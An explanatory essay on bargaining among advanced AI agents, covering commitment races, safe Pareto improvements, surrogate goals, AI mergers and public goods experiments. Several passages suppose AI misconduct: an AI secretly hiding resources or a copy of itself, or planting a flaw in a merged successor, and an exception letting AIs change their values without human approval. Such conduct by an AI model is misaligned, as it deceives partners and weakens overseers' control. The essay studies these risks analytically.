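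If some agents simply give in, the others must refuse unfair demands more often, as Yudkowsky recognised in 2013. Suppose one player in ten accepts any offer. The others must then accept a demand for $9 less than 51 per cent of the time, instead of 56, to make it unprofitable. If more than five players in nine gave in, the demand would be profitable even if the others always refused it.

### Does the rule solve the problem?

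Wei Dai's main doubt was that Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one simple game, and Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general theory of decision-making, even informally. He also thought it plausible that agents will simply try to win commitment races by being as clever as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he had only described properties a solution should have.

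DiGiovanni questions the assumption that the other side will adapt. Yudkowsky's rule discourages unfair demands only from agents that choose their demands in response to it. But an agent following the rule refuses to adapt to the other side's demands, because adapting would make it exploitable. DiGiovanni points out that the other agent can refuse to adapt for the same reason and bind itself to a larger demand.

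The same arithmetic works for a player who believes that its own fair share is $6 of the $10. If it accepts an offer of $5 with a probability just under 4/5, the player making the offer gets slightly less than 5 × 4/5 = $4 on average, and would have done slightly better by offering $6. The rule therefore protects whatever idea of fairness an agent starts with, including a selfish one. Martín Soto made a similar objection in the same exchange.

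Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently intelligent agents won't behave like this. DiGiovanni replies that a large demand can be a reasonable gamble for an agent that doesn't yet know whom it will meet. The agent will lose if it meets another that is equally stubborn, but it may have expected most agents to give in. DiGiovanni doesn't think most agents will make such demands, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but argues only that we can't be confident all of them will avoid the risk, especially if some have unusual values or lose relatively little from conflict.

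An agent using updateless decision theory could do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, so it may not need to race to commit first. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments made out of simple ignorance, such as never having heard of the other side's bargaining rule. But if both agents ignore what they learn about each other's demands, those demands can still clash, like the choices of two drivers who don't look, because the theory doesn't ensure that the agents' starting beliefs match.

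Agents may also refuse to take part in Yudkowsky's proposed procedure, in which they make concessions until they agree. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy negotiating with an aligned one called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a serious conflict. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will have less to fear from a disagreement and might ask for more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had refused.

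Kokotajlo's position lies between these views. He agreed with Yudkowsky that properly rational agents would probably handle such situations well, but was less sure that the AGIs we build will be rational in this sense. Developers might build agents that follow standard game theory, or an AI might pick up bad habits early, before it is wise enough to avoid them. The two disagree mainly about whether real agents will become this rational before they make commitments they can't undo.

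Even so, Kokotajlo expects AIs to cooperate considerably better than humans do. Real agents, including AIs, usually begin with some learned or evolved resistance to exploitation, and threats become less profitable as more agents resist. An AI could also avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might demand until it had found a good bargaining strategy. Governments can also suppress threats. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Kokotajlo thinks AIs as competent as humans would most likely argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up a stable government.

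Dai was not convinced, because people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and governments negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from humans, or leave these decisions to them, might do no better. Exploitation could also be much worse than it is today. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent them from rebelling, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that left the decisions to humans would do about as well as humans, but thought that AIs that learned from humans could in principle surpass them.

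### A model of bargaining in two phases

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how commitments made in advance could affect a later negotiation. The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and each eventually commits to a program that will bargain for it. The first phase has no fixed deadline. It lasts until both know which program the other has chosen, which depends on when they commit and how quickly they can verify each other's choices.

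During the first phase, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- **Commit.** It can choose a program, or just limit its future choices, for example by promising never to accept less than 50 per cent or by handing the decision to a successor.
- **Control what it learns.** It can open or close a channel that would tell it what the other has committed to.
- **Prepare.** It can think more about strategy or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

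In the second phase, the programs exchange their demands and their plans for what to do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If Alice's program demands 50 per cent and Bob's demands 70, both carry out their fallback plans, which could mean walking away or fighting.

The programs can make conditional demands. Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program will eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. In the usual model of program equilibrium, the players choose their programs at the same time, but DiGiovanni's agents can commit at different times and in several steps, and their abilities can change along the way.

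In the model, an agent might have a reason to choose not to know something. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a large demand, but only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can show him that it won't by closing her channel. This is risky because Bob might close his channel for the same reason.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information in Fearon's sense. Bargaining can still fail in the model, so solving the problems of private information and enforcement wouldn't guarantee an efficient outcome. The model also leaves out reputation, which might restrain agents that expect to deal with many others.

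### Why the agents may not reach an equilibrium

Economists usually predict that rational bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium. This requires each agent to anticipate accurately enough what the other will do. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up to the model, DiGiovanni argues that agents may have a reason to avoid learning what they would need to know to do this.

Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that Bob can inspect. If Bob looks at the program before he commits, he could choose a compatible demand and avoid a conflict. But Alice's program may be able to detect whether he looked. If he did, he probably intends to adapt to her demands, so Alice has a reason to make her program demand more in that case.

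Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and a fight would leave each with 10. Bob expects Alice's program to demand 70 if he looks, which would leave him with 30. If he commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 if their demands are compatible and 10 if they aren't. He expects to do better this way whenever he thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 50 per cent. If he puts it at 60 per cent, he expects 34 on average from not looking, and knowingly accepts a 40 per cent chance of a fight.

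Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash. But Alice then has a reason to demand more from programs of this kind, so he faces the same choice again. The agents could avoid the problem if they were sure to reason alike. However, two agents that follow the same decision theory can still model the situation differently and notice different evidence.

Even intelligent agents may not be able to predict each other well enough without looking. DiGiovanni doubts that they could learn enough from each other's past behaviour, because their earlier dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and both may have changed their minds about other agents since then. Imagining oneself in the other's position works only with agents that think in a similar way. There may be several groups of rational agents whose members can predict one another but not outsiders.

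DiGiovanni proposes asking what each agent is likely to believe about the other, and why, instead of assuming an equilibrium. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that clashes are inevitable, or that it is always rational to risk them. In the example, if Bob thought the chance of compatible demands was 40 per cent instead of 60, he would expect only 26 from committing blindly. He would therefore look at Alice's program and accept 30, and there would be no fight.

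## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the loss when demands clash

Bargainers who can't stop their demands from clashing may still be able to make a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a way to do this without the parties agreeing on who should get what. They make the same demands they would have made anyway, but agree in advance to replace the worst consequence of a clash with a milder one. This is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they were originally going to use.

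### A contest instead of a war

The two evenly matched states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Suppose each must demand either 55 or 45. If both demand 45, they share the remaining 10, and if both demand 55, they fight.

| | B demands 55 | B demands 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 55** | 40, 40 (war) | 55, 45 |
| **A demands 45** | 45, 55 | 50, 50 |

This is a form of Chicken, because each state wants to demand 55 only if the other will settle for 45. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each demands 55 half the time. They fight one time in four, and each gets 47.5 on average.

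Now suppose the states could replace the war with a less destructive contest that has the same winner, such as a simulation of the war that both sides trust. Each state loses 1 by running it, and the loser hands over the territory. The winner ends up with 99 instead of 90 and the loser with −1 instead of −10, so each state's expected payoff from a clash rises from 40 to 49.

If the states changed nothing else, they would have less reason to compromise. A state would get more by demanding 55 than by demanding 45, whether its rival demanded 55 (49 rather than 45) or 45 (55 rather than 50). Both would therefore always demand 55 and get 49. A state that had expected its rival to back down would get 6 less than the 55 it expected, so it would reject the contest.

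Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that each state bargain through a representative who has binding instructions to treat the contest as if it were as bad as the war. The representatives then face the numbers in the table and should make the same demands as before. A state that would have got 55 still gets 55, because its rival's representative is just as keen to avoid a clash as before. Neither state loses bargaining power, and if they do clash, each gets 49 instead of 40. In the equilibrium above, their average rises to 49.75. The shortfall after a clash drops from 100 to 10 per cent, since they keep 18 of the 20 that a war would have destroyed.

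The states could have avoided war by agreeing to split the territory equally. But a state that expects to get 55 would refuse, and a state that doesn't expect this might pretend that it does. Both states do better with the contest no matter which of them would have backed down, so they don't have to settle who that would have been before agreeing to it.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option when a different one would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. In an example by Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. By default both raise armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. They could instead tell their representatives to raise no army, but to treat rival claims as if they were worth −3 to each. If both then claim the desert, each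 country gets 1. Each must make its instruction depend on the other giving the same one, or a country could gain by sending an army against an unarmed rival.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to someone who sets the rules for others. A market designer, for example, may be able to tell that one set of rules is better for everyone than another without predicting exactly how people will behave under either.

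The parties still have to agree on a replacement. If state A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and state B thinks the chances are even, they will prefer different lotteries. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it brings back some of the original dispute.

### Surrogate goals

An AI system might be able to make a similar change on its own by giving itself a surrogate goal for others to threaten. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), traces the idea to unpublished work that Oesterheld did at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

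Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down a hospital unless an AI pays. The AI could modify itself to care just as much about preventing something harmless, such as the deletion of a particular meaningless file. If deleting the file is slightly easier than burning down the hospital, the blackmailer will threaten to do that instead. The AI pays as often as before, but when it refuses, the blackmailer deletes the file and the hospital is unharmed.

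This works only if the AI is as likely to give in to a threat involving the file as to one involving the hospital. If it gave in more often, blackmail would become more profitable, and if it gave in less often, blackmailers would go back to threatening the hospital. According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), the AI doesn't have to change its values in general, as long as it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

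### Promises that others can check afterwards

It may be hard to verify that a representative really treats a contest that does little damage as if it were a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore studies schemes that rely only on promises whose violation others can detect from the parties' actions.

The simplest kind is a promise not to use some option. In one of their examples, Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating with Bob, and each can make low, medium or high demands. Alice can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. Each person's payoff then rises by exactly 1 for every combination of demands, including those that make the talks fail, so neither has a reason to change their demands.

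Another scheme replaces the real decision with choices on paper. Suppose two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. Each writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. A public lottery then determines what they do, with odds that depend on what they wrote. If both wrote "navy", they go to war half the time and share the disputed waters half the time.

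| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Average payoffs if they use the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2. This leaves the structure of the game unchanged, so the countries should write down whatever they would have done. Everyone can see the result of the lottery and whether the countries obey it, so nobody has to inspect anyone's motives. The extra gains come from outcomes that the countries would not normally reach, in which one of them takes the whole seaway without resistance.

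Schemes can be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any set of promises to give up options would be a safe Pareto improvement. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every large problem of this kind quickly. Even checking one proposed set is as hard as telling whether two networks have the same pattern of connections, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in all cases. Schemes that use papers and a lottery are much easier to find, so superintelligent agents could look for those first.

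Often no such scheme exists. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 7 and 2 when only one driver swerves, both outcomes of that kind are already on the frontier, so helping one driver would hurt the other. A safe improvement therefore has to keep those payoffs the same. To preserve the structure of the game, it must also change each driver's payoffs by multiplying them all by one number and adding another. If such a rule leaves both 7 and 2 unchanged, it leaves every other payoff unchanged too, and a crash is still worth 0.

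If payoffs are in money, the drivers can get round this by selling the cost of a clash to an investor. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the method in a later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026). In this game, it would work as follows:

1. The drivers commit to both swerving on the road, which earns them 12 in total.
2. They also commit to writing down "drive" or "swerve" and making payments so that each ends up with the payoff for the written choices. The investor gets whatever is left, which is 12 if both write "drive", 3 if only one does, and nothing if neither does.
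3. Before writing anything, they sell the investor the right to this money and share the price.

If the drivers write "drive" one time in three, as in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, the right is worth 2.67 on average. If the investor pays that much, each driver's average payoff rises from 4.67 to 6, putting them on the frontier. However, the investor must have no influence on what they write, and the drivers must not raise the price by committing in advance to clash more often. Two superintelligent agents that controlled most of the world's resources might also struggle to find a rich enough investor.

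The same paper tested how often different schemes were possible in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. Changing the representatives' goals, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, could help in about 6 per cent of them, and choices on paper in 9 per cent. Adding payments between the players raised this to 46 per cent, but in most of those games only one player could gain. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are better for comparing the schemes than for predicting how often they would help.

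### Programs that renegotiate

These schemes leave open whether each party would choose to take part, and how the parties would settle on the same improvement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, address both questions for programs that can read each other's code. A simple renegotiating program works in three steps:

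1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it bargains in its original way.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs bargained in their original ways.
3. If the result would be inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep the original result.

For example, suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Renegotiating programs could instead fall back on the third slot, which gives each employer 1.

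Each party has its own reason to use such a program. If the other side won't renegotiate, the party gets what it would have got anyway, and if the two sides agree on an improvement, it does at least as well. This assumes that nobody treats a program worse for being willing to renegotiate.

The programs can propose different improvements, as each can list all the outcomes it would accept, given the other's code, and a rule then picks an outcome that is on both lists. The parties don't need to fight over this rule, because they can get the same results under a different rule by changing their lists.

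DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, each party will be willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least the payoff it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. In Chicken, this minimum is 2, the payoff for swerving while the other driver drives on. To avoid a crash, driver I can list outcomes that give driver II exactly 2 and driver I at least 2. The list shouldn't encourage driver II to hold out, because it offers driver II no more than giving way would. If both drivers do this, their lists overlap at the outcome where each gets 2.

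Driver I may not want to list the outcome in which both get 6, because it would give driver II a reason to insist on 6. Without it, driver II might accept 2 and let driver I have 7.

### How weak the floor can be

The value of the guarantee depends on the efficient outcomes available and on how bad a clash would be.

| Dispute | Each party's payoff from a clash | Floor | Guaranteed to each after renegotiation |
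|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the meeting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dividing 100, war costs each side 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Dividing 100, war costs each side 80 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

If the parties can divide 100 in any way, the efficient outcomes include both 100–0 and 0–100, so the guaranteed minimum is zero for both. That guarantee doesn't help two states that can each expect 40 from a war. If war would instead do 80 in damage to each, the guarantee keeps them from ending up with −30, but they may still both get nothing and waste the whole 100.

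Repeated renegotiation won't necessarily bring the parties to the frontier. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that it doesn't guarantee a result meaningfully above the floor, even if every round makes both sides better off.

Suppose two states start from the floor of zero and have ten rounds to divide the 100. State A believes that B will eventually let it have 99 if A has offered B 1 by then. A therefore raises its offer by only 0.1 each round. B has the same belief about A and does the same. After ten rounds each has 1, and they have wasted the other 98. However many rounds there are, some beliefs will leave the parties as close to the floor as we like. Parties who each act sensibly given their beliefs can therefore reach very wasteful results, though this does not show that such results are likely.

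The guaranteed floor is less secure than the theorem suggests, because a party may have reason to exploit it. According to the CLR agenda, if a program offers this fallback to every program that renegotiates, the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems a simple fix, but CLR had not yet confirmed that it works.

### How AI systems could fail to adopt these schemes

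CLR expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. Its agenda is mainly about how AIs or their developers could mistakenly rule out these improvements before they are needed.

Making clashes less harmful could encourage larger demands. If a state chose its representative's demand itself, knowing that the contest would mean a loss of only 1, it would always demand 55. A rival that foresaw this might refuse to take part. To reassure the rival, a party may have to show that its demands don't depend on whether the rival takes part, or even on whether it expects the rival to. The agenda leaves open which of these a rival would require.

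For surrogate goals, this could make the order of decisions crucial. An AI that adopts the goal first has something to lose when it later chooses its demands. But if it locks in its demands first, it may choose them knowing that the threats it provokes will target a goal it doesn't yet care about. In a commitment race, AIs would be under pressure to settle their demands first. Waiting could also be a mistake if a party that moves second has less reason to join a scheme.

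Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but that rule could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans. Developers would have to word the exception carefully so that an AI couldn't use it to excuse other changes.

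AIs may also reason badly about these schemes. CLR found that the models available in April 2026 were mostly bad at this, even when given a lot of background material, and it thinks general progress in AI may not fix the problem. It plans to test when models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. But training models to avoid such commitments could backfire if it also made them delay commitments that these schemes need. Even if nothing rules the schemes out, a conflict could start before the AIs adopt one.

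## Merging several agents into one

The methods described so far leave the parties as separate agents with different aims. Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that AIs could instead merge. Two AIs would jointly build a third whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, and then give it everything they know and own. Alternatively, both could rewrite themselves to pursue the compromise goal, if each could verify that the other had done so.

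Companies face a similar choice between trading and merging. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because of private information. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, because managers and employees have their own aims and have to be monitored. An AI built to want the compromise wouldn't need monitoring. Dai therefore thought that merging would suit AIs much better than companies, and that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily become one.

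### Why a merger would need no later enforcement

A treaty is at risk as long as someone could gain by breaking it. In Dai's example of the die roll, state A could attack after losing because it still had its army and wanted B's territory. If both armies belonged to a successor that wanted to carry out the result, nobody would have both the motive and the means to attack. Merging would also help when one state is about to become stronger, because the new strength would belong to the successor.

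The parties only have to check once, during construction, that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

The handover is risky, because an AI that transfers its resources first could be left with nothing. Dai later suggested that the successor pursue the compromise only if both AIs transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor uses those resources exactly as that AI would have, so neither loses by going first.

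Dai conjectured that AIs could enforce the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's code. AIs that could read each other's code would probably all adopt one decision procedure, making them in effect a single machine spread over several places. Either method could replace courts, but Dai accepted that the AIs would still have to bargain over what to agree on.

### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

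Each feasible outcome can be plotted as a point on a graph with one agent's payoff on each axis. If the agents can use lotteries, the set of these points is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A lottery between two outcomes gives average payoffs somewhere on that line.

Given weights w₁ and w₂, we can look for the outcome with the largest w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, so we find the largest sum by sliding that line outwards until it is about to leave the set. With the right slope, the line can make its last contact at any point on the frontier. Every efficient outcome therefore maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from this standard result.

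If the only possible payoffs were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with no lotteries between them, all three outcomes would be efficient, but no weights would select (4, 4). A coin toss between the first two gives each agent 5 on average, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient once lotteries are allowed.

Conversely, any option that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive, since a Pareto improvement would raise the sum. If one weight is zero, the chosen option may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose again that agent 1 has no use for more than 49 per cent of a stock of computing power. A successor that gave agent 2 no weight would be indifferent between giving agent 1 49 per cent and giving it everything, although the second choice wastes 51 per cent. Che and colleagues show that maximising in stages solves this problem. The successor could first give agent 1 all it can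 use, and then choose among the remaining options by maximising a sum in which both agents have positive weight.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum in a different way. Suppose that a group and all its members choose between gambles as standard decision theory requires, that they agree on the odds, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this to a machine with two owners. If the owners share the same beliefs, the machine's plan can be efficient only if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with weights that never change.

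### The weights decide who gets what

In the earlier dispute over computing power, agent 1 values a share x at √x and agent 2 values the remaining share at 1 − x, so the frontier is u₂ = 1 − u₁². If they merge into a successor that puts weight w on agent 1's utility and 1 − w on agent 2's, the successor maximises wu₁ + (1 − w)(1 − u₁²). The maximum is at u₁ = w ÷ (2(1 − w)), capped at 1.

| Weight on agent 1 | Agent 1's share | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Same result as |
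|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | – |
| 53.6% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.67 | Nash solution |
| 55.3% | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
| 58.6% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | Equal shares |
| 66.7% or more | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | – |

Every row is efficient, so the agents still have to bargain over which weights to use. Agents that would have disagreed over whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can disagree just as strongly over whether the weight should be 53.6 or 55.3 per cent.

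Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the agents' payoffs have no common unit. If agent 1 doubled all its payoff numbers, a successor with equal weights would give agent 1 the whole stock.

Sometimes the weights alone can't select the split the parties want. For the two states that value every part of a territory equally, equal weights make all divisions equally good, and any other weights give one state everything. The successor then needs an extra rule, such as dividing the land in half.

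*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives a harder case. One AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, and neither cares about anything else. If their successor weighted the two goals equally, it would put all its resources into whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

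Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the two goals. But a successor that follows standard decision theory would never value the toss above the better of its two results, so it would have no reason to toss the coin if one goal was more promising. The AIs would have to toss the coin before building the successor. Otherwise, as Dai points out, two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into one that is irrational under that theory.

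### Critch's result on different beliefs

Differing beliefs can prevent a merger too. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which would be worth 2 if spent on something else, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance and expect only 1.35 from trying either one, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

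*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that an efficient successor would instead use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It would therefore try both guesses if the contents went to whichever AI was right. It would also shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the successor observed. If party i starts with weight wᵢ and its beliefs gave the observations so far a probability of pᵢ, its new weight is proportional to wᵢ × pᵢ.

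In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, even though neither cares about the colour.

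If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. Critch proved that no robot with fixed weights could give Alice and Bob an expected 27 each.

Even a mild disagreement can shift almost all the control to one agent over many observations. Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights, and one thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening each day while the other thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If the event happens ten days in a row, the first AI's weight rises to about 95 per cent.

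Such a plan is on the frontier only when each party judges it by its own beliefs. Alice and Bob expect a total of 54, but the bet always produces 30, and cutting the cake in half would produce 40. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that a deal based on different beliefs is less convincing than one based on different tastes, because at least one party may be mistaken. They propose counting a change as an improvement only if some shared belief could also justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would prefer it only if the chance of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third.

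The loser of a bet may also want to back out. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. This is a serious problem for two countries that share an AI but keep their own armies, but less serious after a full merger, because the loser no longer controls anything it could withdraw.

Dai replied that AIs would probably use a decision procedure that their merged successor could also use, and suspected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen at the start, might already be one. In Critch's mathematics, the efficient plan maximises a sum whose weights are fixed at the start. The weights appear to shift only when the successor reconsiders its choice after each observation, so an updateless successor could carry out the bet without a separate rule for changing them. But Dai had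 not spent much time on this idea, and set aside the problem of agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations.

### What could go wrong

Today's AI systems have no utility function that anyone knows how to separate from the rest of the network. Dai answered that AIs might not need to write their goals as a formula. Two AIs might instead find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. AIs with separable goals might also outcompete the rest, because they could merge.

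Dai acknowledged that AIs would probably also have to look inside the parts that encode their goals before they could agree on the weights. They could instead negotiate a looser set of compromise values, but checking whether the successor had adopted them would be harder. Dai thought AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would find merging easier, which would put AIs with complicated human values at a disadvantage. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't.

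The safeguard for the handover deals with an AI that openly refuses to transfer its resources, but an AI could secretly keep some back. Suppose each of two AIs controls 100 units and the successor will spend half of everything on each goal. An AI that hides 20 gets 90 from the successor and still has its 20, for a total of 110 instead of 100. It could also hide a copy of itself, or plant a flaw that later turns the successor towards the saboteur's goal. Inspectors could look for all of these, but this again raises Soto's question of whether detection would improve faster than cheating.

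A trusted third party could help verify that AIs had rewritten themselves as promised. Dai recognised that this might stop working once only two merged groups were left, because there would be no third party.

Even a perfect merger would not remove Hanson's worry that agents with the same values can coordinate badly. johnswentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* describes a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars without the salespeople knowing which ones. The two departments sit apart and rarely talk, though neither is hiding anything. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* describes doily-makers who know their work has customers but have to find them.

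A merged AI could avoid the dealership's problem by giving all its parts the same records. This would be harder if the parts were so far apart that messages took hours, or if each part learned more than it could pass on.

### The nearest human practices

A company merger puts two businesses under one management, which can settle disputes between them without a court. But the merger can't change what the staff want, so a manager who wanted a larger department before it will still want one afterwards.

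Royal families sometimes married to join two realms under one heir. The heir was a kind of joint successor, but the families could neither choose the heir's values nor check them, and rulers usually kept their power until they died. The plan could also fail by chance. Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon married in 1469. When Isabella died in 1504, Castile passed to their daughter Joanna. Ferdinand then remarried and had a son who would have inherited Aragon, separating it from Castile, but the boy died within hours of his birth.

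In a federation, states give some of their powers to a common government and bargain over how much say each will have in it. The founders of the United States gave every state two seats in the Senate and divided the House of Representatives by population. But the states kept their own governments and much of their citizens' loyalty. Eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the others fought a civil war to stop them.

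An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes that the United States and China create a joint AI lab. If they only promised to share their best models, either could secretly keep a better one for itself. The joint lab is meant to be the best in the world, so that both countries know they have access to the most advanced AI. Unlike Dai's AIs, the two governments would keep their other resources and separate aims, so each would still have a reason to try to build a better AI in secret.

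## Large groups: free riding and human institutions

Most of the bargains described so far involve two parties. In a larger group, each member can hope to benefit from an agreement without contributing to it. Economists call this free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes a passage from the 1730s in which the philosopher David Hume describes the problem. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if either backs out. But a thousand people would struggle to agree on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the expense to the others.

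### The public goods game

Economists study free riding with a game in which four players get 20 units each and choose how many to put into a common pool. Every unit in the pool pays 0.4 to each player, whoever put it in. A contributed unit is therefore worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor.

| Players who contribute all 20 units | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
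| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players. Contributing everything lowers a player's payoff by 12, whatever the others do. If the players play only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and each gets 20 instead of the 32 they would get if everyone contributed everything.

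Playing repeatedly can help. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody free rides, and nobody contributes after that. A free rider gains 12 once and loses 12 in every later round, so free riding is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is less than half. But this arrangement is fragile in a large group. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of failing to contribute by mistake in any round, four players all contribute 96 per cent of the time, and a hundred players only 37 per cent of the time. A large group needs a way to punish the person responsible without ending cooperation for everyone.

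### Punishment and talk in the laboratory

In experiments, people usually contribute a good deal at first and then less and less. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. If everyone gave 80 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions that started at 10 units would fall to about 1.3 by the tenth round.

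Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had people play the four-player game above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings. Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings from that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 unit, and later points cost progressively more.

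When players met a new group every round, they contributed about 19 per cent of their units if they couldn't punish each other and 58 per cent if they could. They punished free riders even though they couldn't benefit from it. In groups that stayed together, more than four-fifths of the players contributed everything in the last round when they could punish, while over half of the same people contributed nothing in the last round when they couldn't.

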